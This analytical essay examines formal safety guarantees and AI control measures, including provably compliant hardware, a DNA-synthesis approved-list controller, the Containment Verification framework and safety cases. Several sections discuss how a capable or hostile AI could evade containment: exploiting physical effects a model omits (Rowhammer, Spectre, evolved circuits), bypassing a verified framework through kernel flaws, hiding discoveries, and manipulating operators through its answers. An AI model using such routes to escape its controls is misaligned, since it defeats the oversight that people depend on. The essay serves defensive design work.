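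In October 2026, an AI result overturned two hypotheses that researchers had used for decades as starting points for reductions. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and the first hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. The second was that no method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points could lower the exponent below 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, refuted both, reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

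The practical saving is tiny. For a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 means less than 2 per cent fewer steps, before counting overheads. The cryptography that protects the internet doesn't depend on either hypothesis. But researchers had used 3SUM to argue that many geometry problems can't be solved much faster, and the premise of those arguments no longer holds. Both hypotheses had seemed safe to the people who knew them best, which is uncomfortable for anyone relying on a reduction.

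Two months later, on 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They believe the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. Both brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

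*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (*The Record*, December 2026) reported that on 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, though it too saw no immediate threat. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) cited a Financial Times report that one widely used standard in online finance had not been broken.

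Because the companies named no algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether any of the weakened schemes had a security reduction. For those that did, a mathematical weakness could mean that the underlying problem is easier than people thought, which would cast doubt on every scheme that relies on it. It could also mean that the reduction was too inefficient to rule out the attack, in which case the problem might still be as hard as people thought.

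### Repairing an assumption

Defenders learned what to fix from each of these attacks. CompCert's developer extended the proof to cover the kind of code in which Csmith had found bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests the edges of verified systems and detects 13 of their 16 bugs. The attack that broke SIKE did not affect schemes based on other hard problems, which were ready to use.

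In July, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued that AI had become good at this work at an ideal moment (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world is already replacing its old public-key algorithms, so an attack on a candidate such as HAWK can stop people from adopting a weak scheme. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems at once. The December announcement weakens his argument somewhat because it concerns algorithms already in wide use, but the newer standards have so far held up.

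Designers can also avoid depending on one assumption. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real internet connections, always alongside an older method, so that an eavesdropper would have had to break both. As with a pair of proof checkers, the second method adds less protection if a single advance, such as a general improvement in AI mathematics, could help attackers defeat both.

Replacing an assumption is usually much slower than repairing a program. A phone with the KRACK update is protected from then on, but a new encryption method can't protect messages that somebody recorded years ago and can now decrypt. Hardware is even harder to fix. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts and the rule enforcement module of Wang and colleagues rely on digital signatures that a chip checks before allowing any action. If a chip can check only one kind of signature and AI finds a way to forge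 it, somebody has to replace the chip, even though the proof about it is still correct.

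## Whether an AI could exploit physics missing from the model

A proof about a chip assumes that the chip's transistors behave as the model describes. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the guarantees of provably compliant hardware to immutable laws of physics. On this view, running a forbidden program on such a chip would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. But the chip's rules hold only because of how its materials behave. If an AI could make those materials behave differently from the model, the chip might break its rules even though the proof was still correct.

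People often describe this worry as an AI discovering "new physics", a phrase that covers three possibilities:

- **Unknown laws:** Nature may contain particles or forces that no physicist has discovered.
- **Unknown consequences of known laws:** The liquid in the heated tank might react at 70°C in a way that follows from ordinary chemistry but that no chemist has ever seen.
- **Omitted effects:** Chemists may know all about the reaction, but the engineer who wrote the world model left it out.

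Unknown laws are the most dramatic possibility and probably the least important for the safety proofs people are likely to write soon.

### Unknown laws

The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology. He calls these laws the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity.

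The Core Theory doesn't explain the Big Bang or the inside of a black hole. It is an effective field theory, which describes nature accurately up to some energy but doesn't describe what happens above it. Carroll's central point is that such a theory specifies the range where it applies. Once physicists have tested it within that range, they can expect it to stay accurate there, whatever deeper theory replaces it.

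Carroll trusts the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts and puts everyday phenomena below about 10⁹. An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains when it crosses one volt. Breaking a chemical bond takes less than about 10 eV, and a splitting uranium nucleus releases about 2 × 10⁸ eV. In a tank at 80°C, the typical thermal energy of a molecule is about 0.03 eV, so Carroll's limit is about three trillion times higher. The limit applies to the energy of a single collision, not to the total energy in the tank, which is far more than 10¹¹ eV.

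An undiscovered particle could affect the tank only if it were light enough for everyday processes to produce or if it carried a force between ordinary particles. Heavy particles carry forces only over very short distances. For a particle whose mass is equivalent to an energy M, the range is about ħc/M, where ħc is 2 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolt-metres. If M is 10¹¹ eV, the range is 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about a four-hundredth of a proton's radius. More generally, new physics at an energy Λ usually changes a process at a lower energy E by a fraction of about (E/Λ)². For a 10 eV chemical reaction and a Λ of 10¹¹ eV, the change is about one part in 10²⁰.

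A light particle that interacted strongly with ordinary matter should already have appeared in experiments. In quantum field theory, if a particle can bounce off an electron, an electron and its antiparticle can collide and produce that particle. Any light particle still undiscovered should therefore interact very weakly, which would also make it hard to use. Neutrinos, which physicists discovered in 1956, illustrate the difficulty. In 2012 a team at Fermilab in the United States used neutrinos to send a message through 240 metres of rock. The experiment required a large particle accelerator and a detector weighing many tonnes, and the link carried about one bit every ten seconds.

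Omohundro cited Carroll in 2024, in reply to Dickson's claim that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. Omohundro added that we can use the theory to calculate how much time and energy an AI would need to reach conditions the theory doesn't cover, for example by creating a black hole.

A commenter objected that particles above 10¹¹ eV are common because cosmic rays bring them to Earth. About one such particle a second does strike each square metre of the upper atmosphere, and in 1991 a detector recorded one with 3.2 × 10²⁰ eV, roughly the energy of a gently thrown baseball. But an AI would have to produce or direct these particles to exploit them. Omohundro pointed out that the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator ever built, needs a 27-kilometre ring of magnets. Accelerators may become smaller, since experimental laser-driven ones have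 brought electrons to almost 10¹⁰ eV in 30 centimetres. Even an AI that could produce high-energy particles would still be far from finding a useful new effect.

The same commenter mentioned dark matter, which the Core Theory doesn't explain. Omohundro replied that it has no measurable effect on systems on Earth. At the density astronomers estimate, the Earth contains about half a kilogram of dark matter.

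Carroll allows for loopholes, including an unexpected failure of quantum field theory, but the Core Theory is still among the safest assumptions for a proof about an ordinary machine. However, engineers almost never derive their models from it.

### Unknown consequences of known laws

The commenter who raised cosmic rays was more persuasive about the gap between fundamental laws and engineering. The commenter doubted that someone who knew the Core Theory perfectly but had never seen water freeze could predict how it freezes under pressure, including forms such as ice VII, which appears at room temperature above about 20,000 atmospheres.

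Exact calculation is infeasible because describing the quantum state of n particles that each have two possible states can take 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a gram of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules. Engineers therefore use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors, and fit them to measurements. They also add generous margins to suppress effects they can't model. The commenter thought this gap between models and actual physics would defeat formal verification.

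Another commenter, who had worked on molecular simulations, replied that an unlimited computer running the Standard Model would correctly predict the freezing point of water. Gravity between molecules and the weak nuclear force make no noticeable difference to freezing, which leaves nuclei, electrons and light. Physicists have tested the theory of electrons and light extremely well, and two very different ways of measuring one of its constants agree to about one part in 100 million. That is like two measurements of the distance from Boston to San Francisco differing by 4 centimetres.

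The reply also defended the approximations. For decades, the standard method for calculating the properties of semiconductors gave band gaps (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current) that were too small. Everyone in the field knew this, and researchers kept publishing the wrong values instead of adjusting the method, which is good evidence that they weren't simply tuning their calculations to match experiments.

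Both commenters can be right. The reply gives good reasons to think that freezing follows from known laws, but no practical way for engineers to derive it. Its author probably agreed with the objection as it applied to formal verification.

The commenter went too far in suggesting that nobody would notice if turbulence or manufacturing contradicted the Standard Model, just as the errors in Newton's theory of gravity had looked like noise until Einstein replaced it. In fact, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, 56 years before Einstein explained why. Omohundro gave the modern example of the proton's radius, about which physicists wrote hundreds of papers when measurements differed by 4 per cent. However, turbulence is too complex to calculate, unlike Mercury's orbit or the proton.

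A system can fail in a surprising way even if the known fundamental laws are correct. In 1998 the HIV drug ritonavir began to crystallise in a form that its manufacturer had never seen, though every atom obeyed the known laws. The new crystals dissolved much less easily, so the capsules no longer worked properly and the company had to withdraw them. An AI that was much better than chemists at predicting crystal forms might have found the new form by computation, and a hostile one could have kept it secret.

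This makes it hard to locate Ammann's capability ceiling, the point where an AI can discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. The ceiling may be far off if "principle" means a fundamental law, but AI could reach it much sooner if the word includes a surprising crystal or chemical reaction.

An AI might also arrange matter so that an ordinary statistical assumption fails. Physicists deriving the behavior of gases usually assume "molecular chaos", meaning that the velocities of two molecules are unrelated before they collide. Omohundro would add this assumption to a formal model as an axiom, but acknowledged that an adversary with fine enough control over matter might violate it. Omohundro thought this unlikely, and it surely is for a tank of liquid.

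Similar assumptions have failed in simpler systems. In 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn used a radio pulse to make magnetic nuclei in a sample spin in step. They soon drifted out of step and their combined signal faded, as if their directions had become random. The order was still present but hidden, and a second pulse restored the signal by bringing the nuclei back into step.

Omohundro cited the world's five million bridges as evidence that engineers' models are reliable, and suggested writing the design rules in Lean so that an AI could prove that its designs follow them. A commenter replied that the rules work because the people using them want bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could search for a design that obeyed every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice probably wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries.

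### Effects the modeller left out

Optimisers have already exploited physical effects on real hardware that models omit. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. Thompson gave it 100 cells and no clock. An engineer would normally want a clock for this task, because a signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds to complete a cycle.

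After several thousand generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. The design also worked less well on another part of the chip.

Designers of digital circuits assume that each cell outputs 0 or 1, that cells affect each other only through their wires, and that identical cells are interchangeable. Thompson's circuit violated all three assumptions, so a proof about its logic diagram would not have described the physical circuit.

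In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, reported an experiment meant to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own repeating signal. Some of the circuits instead picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The researchers had assumed that a circuit's output depends only on what is inside the circuit, so a safety proof that listed the circuit's inputs would have left out the radio waves.

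Both algorithms tested their designs on physical hardware. They could not have found these tricks in a simulator of ideal components, because it would have lacked the effects the tricks relied on. An AI confined to a simulation has the same limitation, except that it may already know about such effects from published research.

Programs can also cause physical effects without a laboratory. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, and programmers assume that the bit changes only when something writes to it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues found that repeatedly accessing one row of memory could disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change their contents. The effect, called Rowhammer, occurred in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The following year, researchers at Google used it to give an ordinary program control of a computer. A proof that the program could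 never write to protected memory would not have prevented this, because the program didn't need to write there.

Tegmark and Omohundro add that even if our universe were a computer simulation, faster-than-light travel would be provably impossible inside it. This holds only if the computer running the simulation has no flaw like Rowhammer.

Omohundro proposes a more careful remedy for Rowhammer, in which researchers would model the electrical disturbance, identify every pattern of memory access that could cause it, and have an AI rewrite programs so that they provably avoid those patterns. This would work if the list of patterns were complete. But in 2021 Google researchers showed that the disturbance could reach rows two steps away, so a model that included only immediate neighbours would have been unsound.

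Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, broke a different assumption. Processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early, then discarding the results if the guess is wrong. Programmers had assumed that this discarded work leaves no trace, but it can leave data in the processor's cache, which makes later requests for that data faster. An attacker who times those requests may be able to infer the program's secrets.

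Spectre required no new physics. Paul Kocher, one of its discoverers, had shown in 1996 that the time a computation takes can reveal a secret key, and processors in the 1990s already executed some instructions before knowing whether they would be needed. Researchers took about two decades to combine these facts into Spectre. An AI that knows the published literature and can try many combinations might do this kind of work much faster.

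Because seL4's proof about secrets leaves out timing, it doesn't rule out attacks like Spectre.

### What AI has contributed to physics

Recent AI work in physics suggests that unknown consequences of known laws deserve more attention than unknown laws. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published gravitational-wave detector designs that a computer search had produced. In simulation, 50 of these designs outperformed the best human designs. The search used only known physics, but it found arrangements that human experts had not thought of.

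Also in 2025, physicists at Emory University trained a neural network on the recorded motion of particles in a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with small grains suspended in it. The network's estimates of the forces showed that a common assumption about how a grain's charge depends on its size was inaccurate. The result corrected a simplified model that physicists had relied on and left the fundamental laws unchanged. Finding the error required measurements of a real plasma.

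In February 2026, OpenAI and physicists including Andrew Strominger published a result about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. A standard argument had implied that one kind of interaction between gluons never occurs at the simplest level of calculation. The argument assumes that the gluons' momenta aren't specially aligned, and the physicists found that the interaction can occur when they are. They worked out examples with up to six gluons. GPT-5.2 Pro then proposed a general formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it.

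Nobody can build anything with this exception, because it arises in a mathematical variant of spacetime with two dimensions of time. But the mistake experts made about it closely resembles the errors that matter for safety proofs. They applied the conclusion of a correct argument to a case that the argument's assumptions excluded.

None of these results revealed a new fundamental law. Discovering one would probably require new experiments, which are often slow and expensive. Deriving consequences from known laws takes mathematics and computation, where AI has improved very quickly. An AI can also run millions of tests on a computer chip using only software. It is therefore more likely to find a missing effect in chips than in particle physics. This is a problem for designs that rely on chips to enforce every other rule.

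### Keeping the system where the theory is accurate

Dalrymple and colleagues propose adding to the specification a requirement that the system never leave the conditions in which its physical theory is known to be accurate. The proof that the system stays within those conditions relies on the same theory, but it isn't circular if it proceeds one step at a time.

Let D be the set of states that are both safe and within the theory's range. The verifier has to show two things:

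1. The system starts in D.
2. From every state in D, every permitted action leads only to states in D, according to the model.

The system starts in D, so the model is accurate at the first step, and the real system is therefore still in D at the next step. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

For the tank, this can protect even against an unknown reaction. Suppose engineers have tested the liquid only up to 65°C. They can lower the cut-off from 76 to 62°C, and the earlier proof then shows that the liquid stays below 62 + 1 + 2 = 65°C. A reaction that starts at 70°C therefore can't begin. However, nobody can then use the tank for anything that needs more than 65°C.

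This is an advantage over a specification that mentions only the known danger at 80°C. It works because temperature is the condition that matters and the controller measures it. If the reaction depends instead on a trace of metal from a new supplier, and the model doesn't include that metal, nobody can enforce a limit on it, and the tank can leave the tested conditions while its temperature stays below 65°C.

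Testing every relevant combination is also impossible for most machines. If ten conditions matter and engineers divide each into ten ranges, there are ten billion combinations. The engineers can test a small fraction and assume the rest are similar, or restrict the machine to the combinations they have tested. That restriction could work for a power station that runs in much the same way every day, but not for an AI that designs new drugs, materials or chips, because its job is to produce things that nobody has tested.

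The hardware cases show how much enforcement can vary. A program could easily have rejected Thompson's circuit for lacking a clock, which gives signals time to settle into a clear 0 or 1. Shielding could have kept out the radio waves in Bird and Layzell's experiment, if someone had thought to require it.

A memory controller can guard against Rowhammer by limiting how often a program accesses a row before the chip restores the row's charge. But a limit that was safe for older memory would fail on some newer chips. The weakest modules in the 2014 tests needed about 139,000 accesses before a bit changed, while some newer chips in 2020 tests needed fewer than 10,000.

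Spectre is harder still, because modern processors constantly execute instructions on a guess, and a rule against doing so would make most programs much slower. Designers instead have to extend the model to include what these guesses can reveal, then prove their software secure in the larger model.

To enforce the requirement for unknown fundamental laws, the specification would have to prohibit equipment that concentrates more than 10¹¹ eV in a single particle. A cap on total energy use would not work, because 10¹¹ eV is only about 16 billionths of a joule, roughly the energy needed to lift a coarse grain of sand a millimetre, and any useful machine uses far more than that in total. Inspectors could check a factory for a large accelerator, but a rule for one factory doesn't stop somebody else from building one.

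Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to specify where each of its parts applies, and want people to be able to check this while the system runs. Omohundro hopes that infrastructure will detect attempts to push it outside its models' range, and that engineers will update the models as knowledge improves. Updates would help with Rowhammer, where the safe limit has changed with each generation of memory. But anyone who can update a model can also weaken it, so every change needs the same scrutiny as the original model, including new physical tests wherever the change widens the permitted conditions.

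## How to state what a guarantee covers

"Provably safe" is a poor description of the heated tank. The proof covers one danger, a temperature of 80°C, and depends on assumptions about the sensor, the heater and the liquid. A buyer told only that the tank is "provably safe" can't know that the proof wouldn't apply with an ice pack on the sensor, and may assume that "safe" also rules out leaks and electric shocks.

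Engineers can prevent this with a scope statement, a written account of what a guarantee covers and what it leaves out. A complete one contains:

- **System boundary:** the hardware, software and people inside the guarantee, such as the tank's sensor, controller and heater.
- **Forbidden outcomes:** events that an observer could recognise, such as a temperature of 80°C.
- **Adversary class:** what attackers can do, what they know and how much computing power they have.
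- **Physical conditions:** the temperatures, voltages and materials for which someone has tested the model.
- **Time horizon:** how long the guarantee lasts before somebody has to renew it.
- **Capability ceiling:** the level of AI ability above which people should stop relying on the assumptions.
- **Assumptions:** each with the evidence for it and the monitor that watches it.
- **Response:** what happens when an assumption fails.
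- **Remaining risks:** dangers outside the guarantee, and who is responsible for them.

A guarantee needs a precise definition of the adversaries it covers, because "any superintelligence" is too vague for a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro asked for formal models of what an adversary can do, and for hardware that is provably safe against "specified levels of attack". An engineer can specify, for example, that attackers may send any message to a machine's network port but can't open its case. A proof that covers every message then holds however intelligent the sender is. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro similarly writes that proofs about software are enough against attackers who use only the designed digital channels, but that physical attacks require a model of the device and proofs that go beyond today's common practice.

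The time horizon can matter in unexpected ways. Ammann suggested limiting how much information an AI can convey through its answers. A commenter on the essay pointed out that this assumes no message shorter than some number of bits, N, can manipulate a person. N has to be set for a particular period, because 1,000 bits from a hostile AI are more dangerous in a minute than over a year. If N were 1,000 bits a day and each answer carried at most 10 bits, an operator could safely ask 100 questions a day. The commenter acknowledged that nobody yet knows good values for N.

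### Listing the assumptions

*Right to History* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, lists its assumptions clearly. It assumes that the core program works as described (A1), that the processor and storage work correctly (A2), and that the AI agent is untrusted (A3). A machine-checked proof of the core program is still future work. Because A1 is listed, readers can see that they have to take the most important component on trust.

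*Proof of Execution* (2026) includes separate terms for its deployment assumptions in its security bound. For instance, one term covers gaps in the record of an agent's actions, and another covers an unreliable clock.

Engineers could do the same for other guarantees. Suppose the forbidden outcome can occur only if at least one of k assumptions fails, and assumption i fails with probability at most εᵢ. Then

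P(forbidden outcome) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

The probability that at least one assumption fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, even if the failures aren't independent. If three assumptions have yearly failure probabilities of at most 0.1, 0.01 and 0.2 per cent, the bound is 0.31 per cent a year. Often nobody can estimate one of these probabilities, especially when attackers are trying to make that assumption fail. The total is then unknown, but writing out the sum shows which assumption lacks evidence.

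### The dispute over DNA synthesis machines

A DNA synthesis machine makes DNA from a sequence that a customer sends. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that these machines refuse to operate "without a proof of safety", as one of several barriers against a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. They also proposed that AI produce only biochemical designs that are "provably safe for humans".

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds replied that this was asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and a proof would also require quantum chemistry.

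Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed an automatic judge of which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would reject any sequence not on it. Hatfield-Dodds's reading was natural given the 2023 wording, but the approved list is a much better proposal because the proof is now about a machine rather than the human body.

Ammann proposed a test between these two, which would check cautiously whether a product could infect human cells.

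| Proposal | What the proof would show | What the proof relies on | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | The product can't harm people | A model of the human body | Far beyond current science |
| Cautious test | The product can't infect people | A model of how infection begins | Blocks some useful therapies |
| Approved list | The machine makes only listed sequences | A model of the machine | Blocks everything new |

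The last drawback is serious for research. DNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences of 100 letters, and no board could review more than a tiny fraction of them. The restriction would hardly affect a laboratory that makes the same few thousand products every year, but one that designs new medicines would have to wait for the board each time. Such a laboratory might reasonably prefer Ammann's test if biologists could show that it was sound.

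### A scope statement for the approved-list machine

The statement for an imaginary machine of this kind might begin as follows:

- **System boundary:** The controller, the memory that holds the approved list, and the valves that release the chemicals.
- **Forbidden outcome:** The controller sends the valves instructions for a sequence that isn't on the current list.
- **Adversary class:** Anyone, including any AI, who knows the full design and can send any number of messages to the network port. These attackers can't touch the machine or sign a list as the board.
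- **Physical conditions:** A room between 15 and 30°C, and a power supply within 5 per cent of its rated voltage.
- **Time horizon:** 90 days from the last inspection.
- **Capability ceiling:** The guarantee lapses if evaluators find that any AI can forge the board's signature, or can use software alone to cause a physical effect that the chip model omits.
- **Remaining risks:** The board answers for errors in the list, the laboratory for physical security and for checking its customers, and the government for other machines.

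The assumptions, monitors and responses fit in a table.

| Assumption | Evidence | Monitor | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller runs the verified program | Inspectors compare its hash with the published one | A security chip repeats the comparison at every start | The valves stay locked |
| The chips behave as modelled | The manufacturer tests them, including for Rowhammer | A second controller of a different design repeats every check | The machine stops |
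| The valves obey only the controller | Inspectors trace the wiring | A meter compares the chemicals used with the log of approved jobs | The machine locks and alerts the inspectors |
| Only the board can sign a list | The board keeps its keys offline | The board compares each machine's list with its own records | The operator shuts the machine down until the board replaces its keys |
| Nobody has opened the case | Inspectors check the seals | Sensors inside the case detect intrusion | The machine erases its keys and locks |

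The controller copies each request into memory that nothing else can write to, so the sender can't change the request after the check. It compares the copy with the list and unlocks the valves only if it finds an exact match. When the job ends, it locks them again. The proof is that the valves start locked, and every step either leaves them locked or unlocks them for a listed sequence. As with the tank, this argument covers any number of steps.

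Comparing hashes instead of whole sequences would make the controller faster, but the proof would then depend on the assumption that nobody can find an unlisted sequence with the same hash as a listed one. The board's signature still depends on cryptography, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a good reason to choose one of the newer standards.

The forbidden outcome refers to instructions because the chemistry of synthesis can produce molecules that differ slightly from the order. A guarantee about the molecules would also need an assumption about how often such errors occur and whether they matter.

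### What the machine's guarantee leaves out

Suppose the board approves a million sequences and wrongly approves one in 100,000. The list then contains about ten dangerous entries. Someone who can recognise one of them can order it, and the machine will make it without breaking the guarantee. A stronger proof about the controller wouldn't prevent this. The board could ask several independent teams to use AI to search the list for mistakes before attackers do. It could also require several board members to sign each new version.

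Physical tampering is outside the adversary class, although the machine has sensors to detect it. An attacker who steals the machine may have months to work on it in private, and no one has proved that the sensors would detect every possible intrusion. Tegmark and Omohundro want this proved. They also suggest that a device could destroy dangerous materials when it detects an intruder, but warn that attackers could trigger this defence to disable equipment. For example, an attacker might be able to stop a hospital from making a medicine just by shaking the machine.

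The guarantee also doesn't apply to any other machine. A customer whose request is refused can try an older model, or a company with no approved list. The 2023 proposal tried to close this gap by requiring proofs from every DNA synthesis machine. Imposing that requirement is a task for governments, so the statement for a single machine shouldn't claim to close the gap.

### Theorem and exclusions in "Containment Verification"

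*Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon and Lav Varshney, is a good model for wording a guarantee about an AI agent. It concerns PocketFlow, the small framework that carries out an agent's requests. The rules let the agent read files only in one folder, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

Moon and Varshney represent the AI as an empty procedure that can return any action of the permitted types, which programmers call "havoc". The proof therefore has to work for every action the AI might choose, including the worst.

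Let s be the state of the framework, a the action that the AI requests, e the resulting event and s′ the next state. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true if the rules allow that step. The theorem has two premises:

1. In a simplified model of the framework, Π holds at every step of every possible series of actions.
2. Every step in a detailed model of the framework matches a step in the simplified one, and the match preserves Π.

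Π therefore holds at every step of the detailed model, whatever the AI does. The proof checker Dafny verified both premises for PocketFlow.

So far this result applies to a model. A separate corollary extends it to the running software, provided that every outside effect the agent can cause corresponds to an event in the model. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity and include it in the trusted base, along with the policy, Dafny and a small piece of connecting code. They don't have to trust the AI, its training or its instructions.

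They describe three ways a deployed system can fail. The proof that the two models match may fail, which Dafny would detect. An effect may bypass the modelled events. Or the policy may not express what people wanted, which Dafny can't detect.

Their own tests produced a failure of the third kind. An AI wrote a specification for an agent that looks up documents. The template it used had a field for tool calls but none for documents, and the AI left the tool-call field empty. The rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was therefore true because there were no recorded calls, and nothing restricted which documents the agent could read. The specification passed Dafny and three quality checks designed to catch bad specifications.

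The exclusions are equally explicit. They include direct calls that avoid the framework, flaws in the operating system, and everything that depends on the meaning of the AI's words, such as lies and manipulation. Moon and Varshney write that a verified framework is "not a complete safety solution" and recommend running it inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage if something goes wrong. Sandboxes have flaws too. In April 2026, researchers disclosed one in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

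Moon and Varshney argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable, because the match between specification and software is a property of ordinary code. This is true of the theorem. But a more capable AI is more likely to find a route around the framework, such as that Linux flaw, and then effect exclusivity fails. A claim about a deployed system therefore needs to state the level of AI capability up to which it holds.

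*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) carefully qualifies its claim about a similar design. It describes the protection as independent of the AI model "insofar as" consequential actions pass through the trusted interface, and it calls the safety claim "correspondingly bounded".

### Where a guarantee fits in a safety case

Even a carefully worded guarantee covers only part of a system. Regulators of dangerous industries often ask for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to AI. The safety case has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period is below some threshold, such as 0.1 per cent.

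They divide the work into six steps, which for a laboratory with an approved-list machine could look like this:

1. Describe the whole system, including the machine, the AI that sends it orders, the staff and the customers.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as the release of a dangerous product.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as the security of the building.
4. Divide the system into parts.
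5. Estimate the risk that each part causes an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Estimate the risk from interactions between the parts.

The machine's guarantee is evidence for step 5. Suppose that without it the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5 per cent from orders for unlisted sequences, 0.02 from errors in the list, 0.03 from tampering and 0.01 from misuse of approved products. The total is at most 0.56 per cent, which is above the threshold. If the guarantee cuts the risk from unlisted sequences to 0.01 per cent, the total falls to at most 0.07 per cent and the laboratory meets the threshold. Most of the remaining risk then comes from tampering and list errors, so the laboratory should work on those next.

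Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument, because it shows that an AI can't cause the outcome while certain restrictions are in place. A red team usually has to support the argument by looking for ways around the restrictions. A proof that covers every message to the machine is more thorough than a red team's search through possible messages, so the red team can concentrate on the list, the case and the staff.

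Measures against misuse cover risks that the proof doesn't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which includes limiting dangerous abilities to vetted users, monitoring for suspicious requests and protecting a model's weights from theft. The laboratory could likewise check who its customers are and look for worrying patterns in their orders.

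Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the AI lacks the ability to cause the harm, or that a red team has tried hard enough to get past the safeguards. Because real attackers may put in more effort, the red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. They acknowledge that it is still hard to convert the difficulty a red team had in getting past the safeguards into an estimate of overall risk. A formal guarantee can provide a firmer figure for the part of the risk it covers, provided the figures for its assumptions are firm too.

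The people who write a safety case, like those who write a world model, can overlook a danger, and reviewers may not notice. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that independent experts write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. They cite Haddon-Cave's report on the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases so that reviewers would concentrate on possible failures. For the DNA machine, the experts would look for assumptions missing from the table.

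The argument also has to stay current. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for attention to risk throughout a system's life. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that AI changes faster than people can update the documents, and that nobody has good enough tools to automate the updates. A guarantee about a controller with a fixed program is much easier to maintain than a claim about a model that its developer updates every few weeks.

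### How a guarantee expires

A theorem's conclusion will hold in 2050 if its assumptions do. But if people's reasons for believing those assumptions become outdated, they should stop relying on the guarantee, even if nothing has gone wrong.

Clymer and colleagues want auditors to revoke a certificate as soon as evidence invalidates the safety case. But a revocation message might not reach every machine, especially if an attacker blocks it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest building an expiry date into the software, which secure hardware would enforce with its own clock. The DNA machine could need a newly signed licence every 90 days. If evaluators found that AI had passed the ceiling, they would stop issuing licences, and every machine would lock within 90 days without receiving any message. A shorter licence would lock the machines sooner, but a failure at the licensing office would also stop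 them sooner. The design also adds an assumption to the table, that nobody can turn back the clock to keep an expired licence valid.

A DNA machine can safely lock its valves when its guarantee expires, but shutting down a power grid or an aircraft may be dangerous, so those systems need a backup that can keep working without the guarantee. If a thousand machines rely on the same claim about what AI can't do, one new model can end all their guarantees on the same day, so their owners can't count on borrowing one another's machines.

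The ceiling has to apply to any AI that an attacker might use. Evaluating only the AI that sends orders to the machine isn't enough, because a more capable one elsewhere may find the flaw and give the attacker a program that exploits it.

Shah and colleagues limit their approach to AI that performs as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence to later work. This relies on their assumption that AI won't improve in very large jumps relative to computing power and research effort, though progress could still be very fast in calendar time. The same reasoning suggests testing a guarantee's capability limit whenever a much stronger model appears, as well as on fixed dates.

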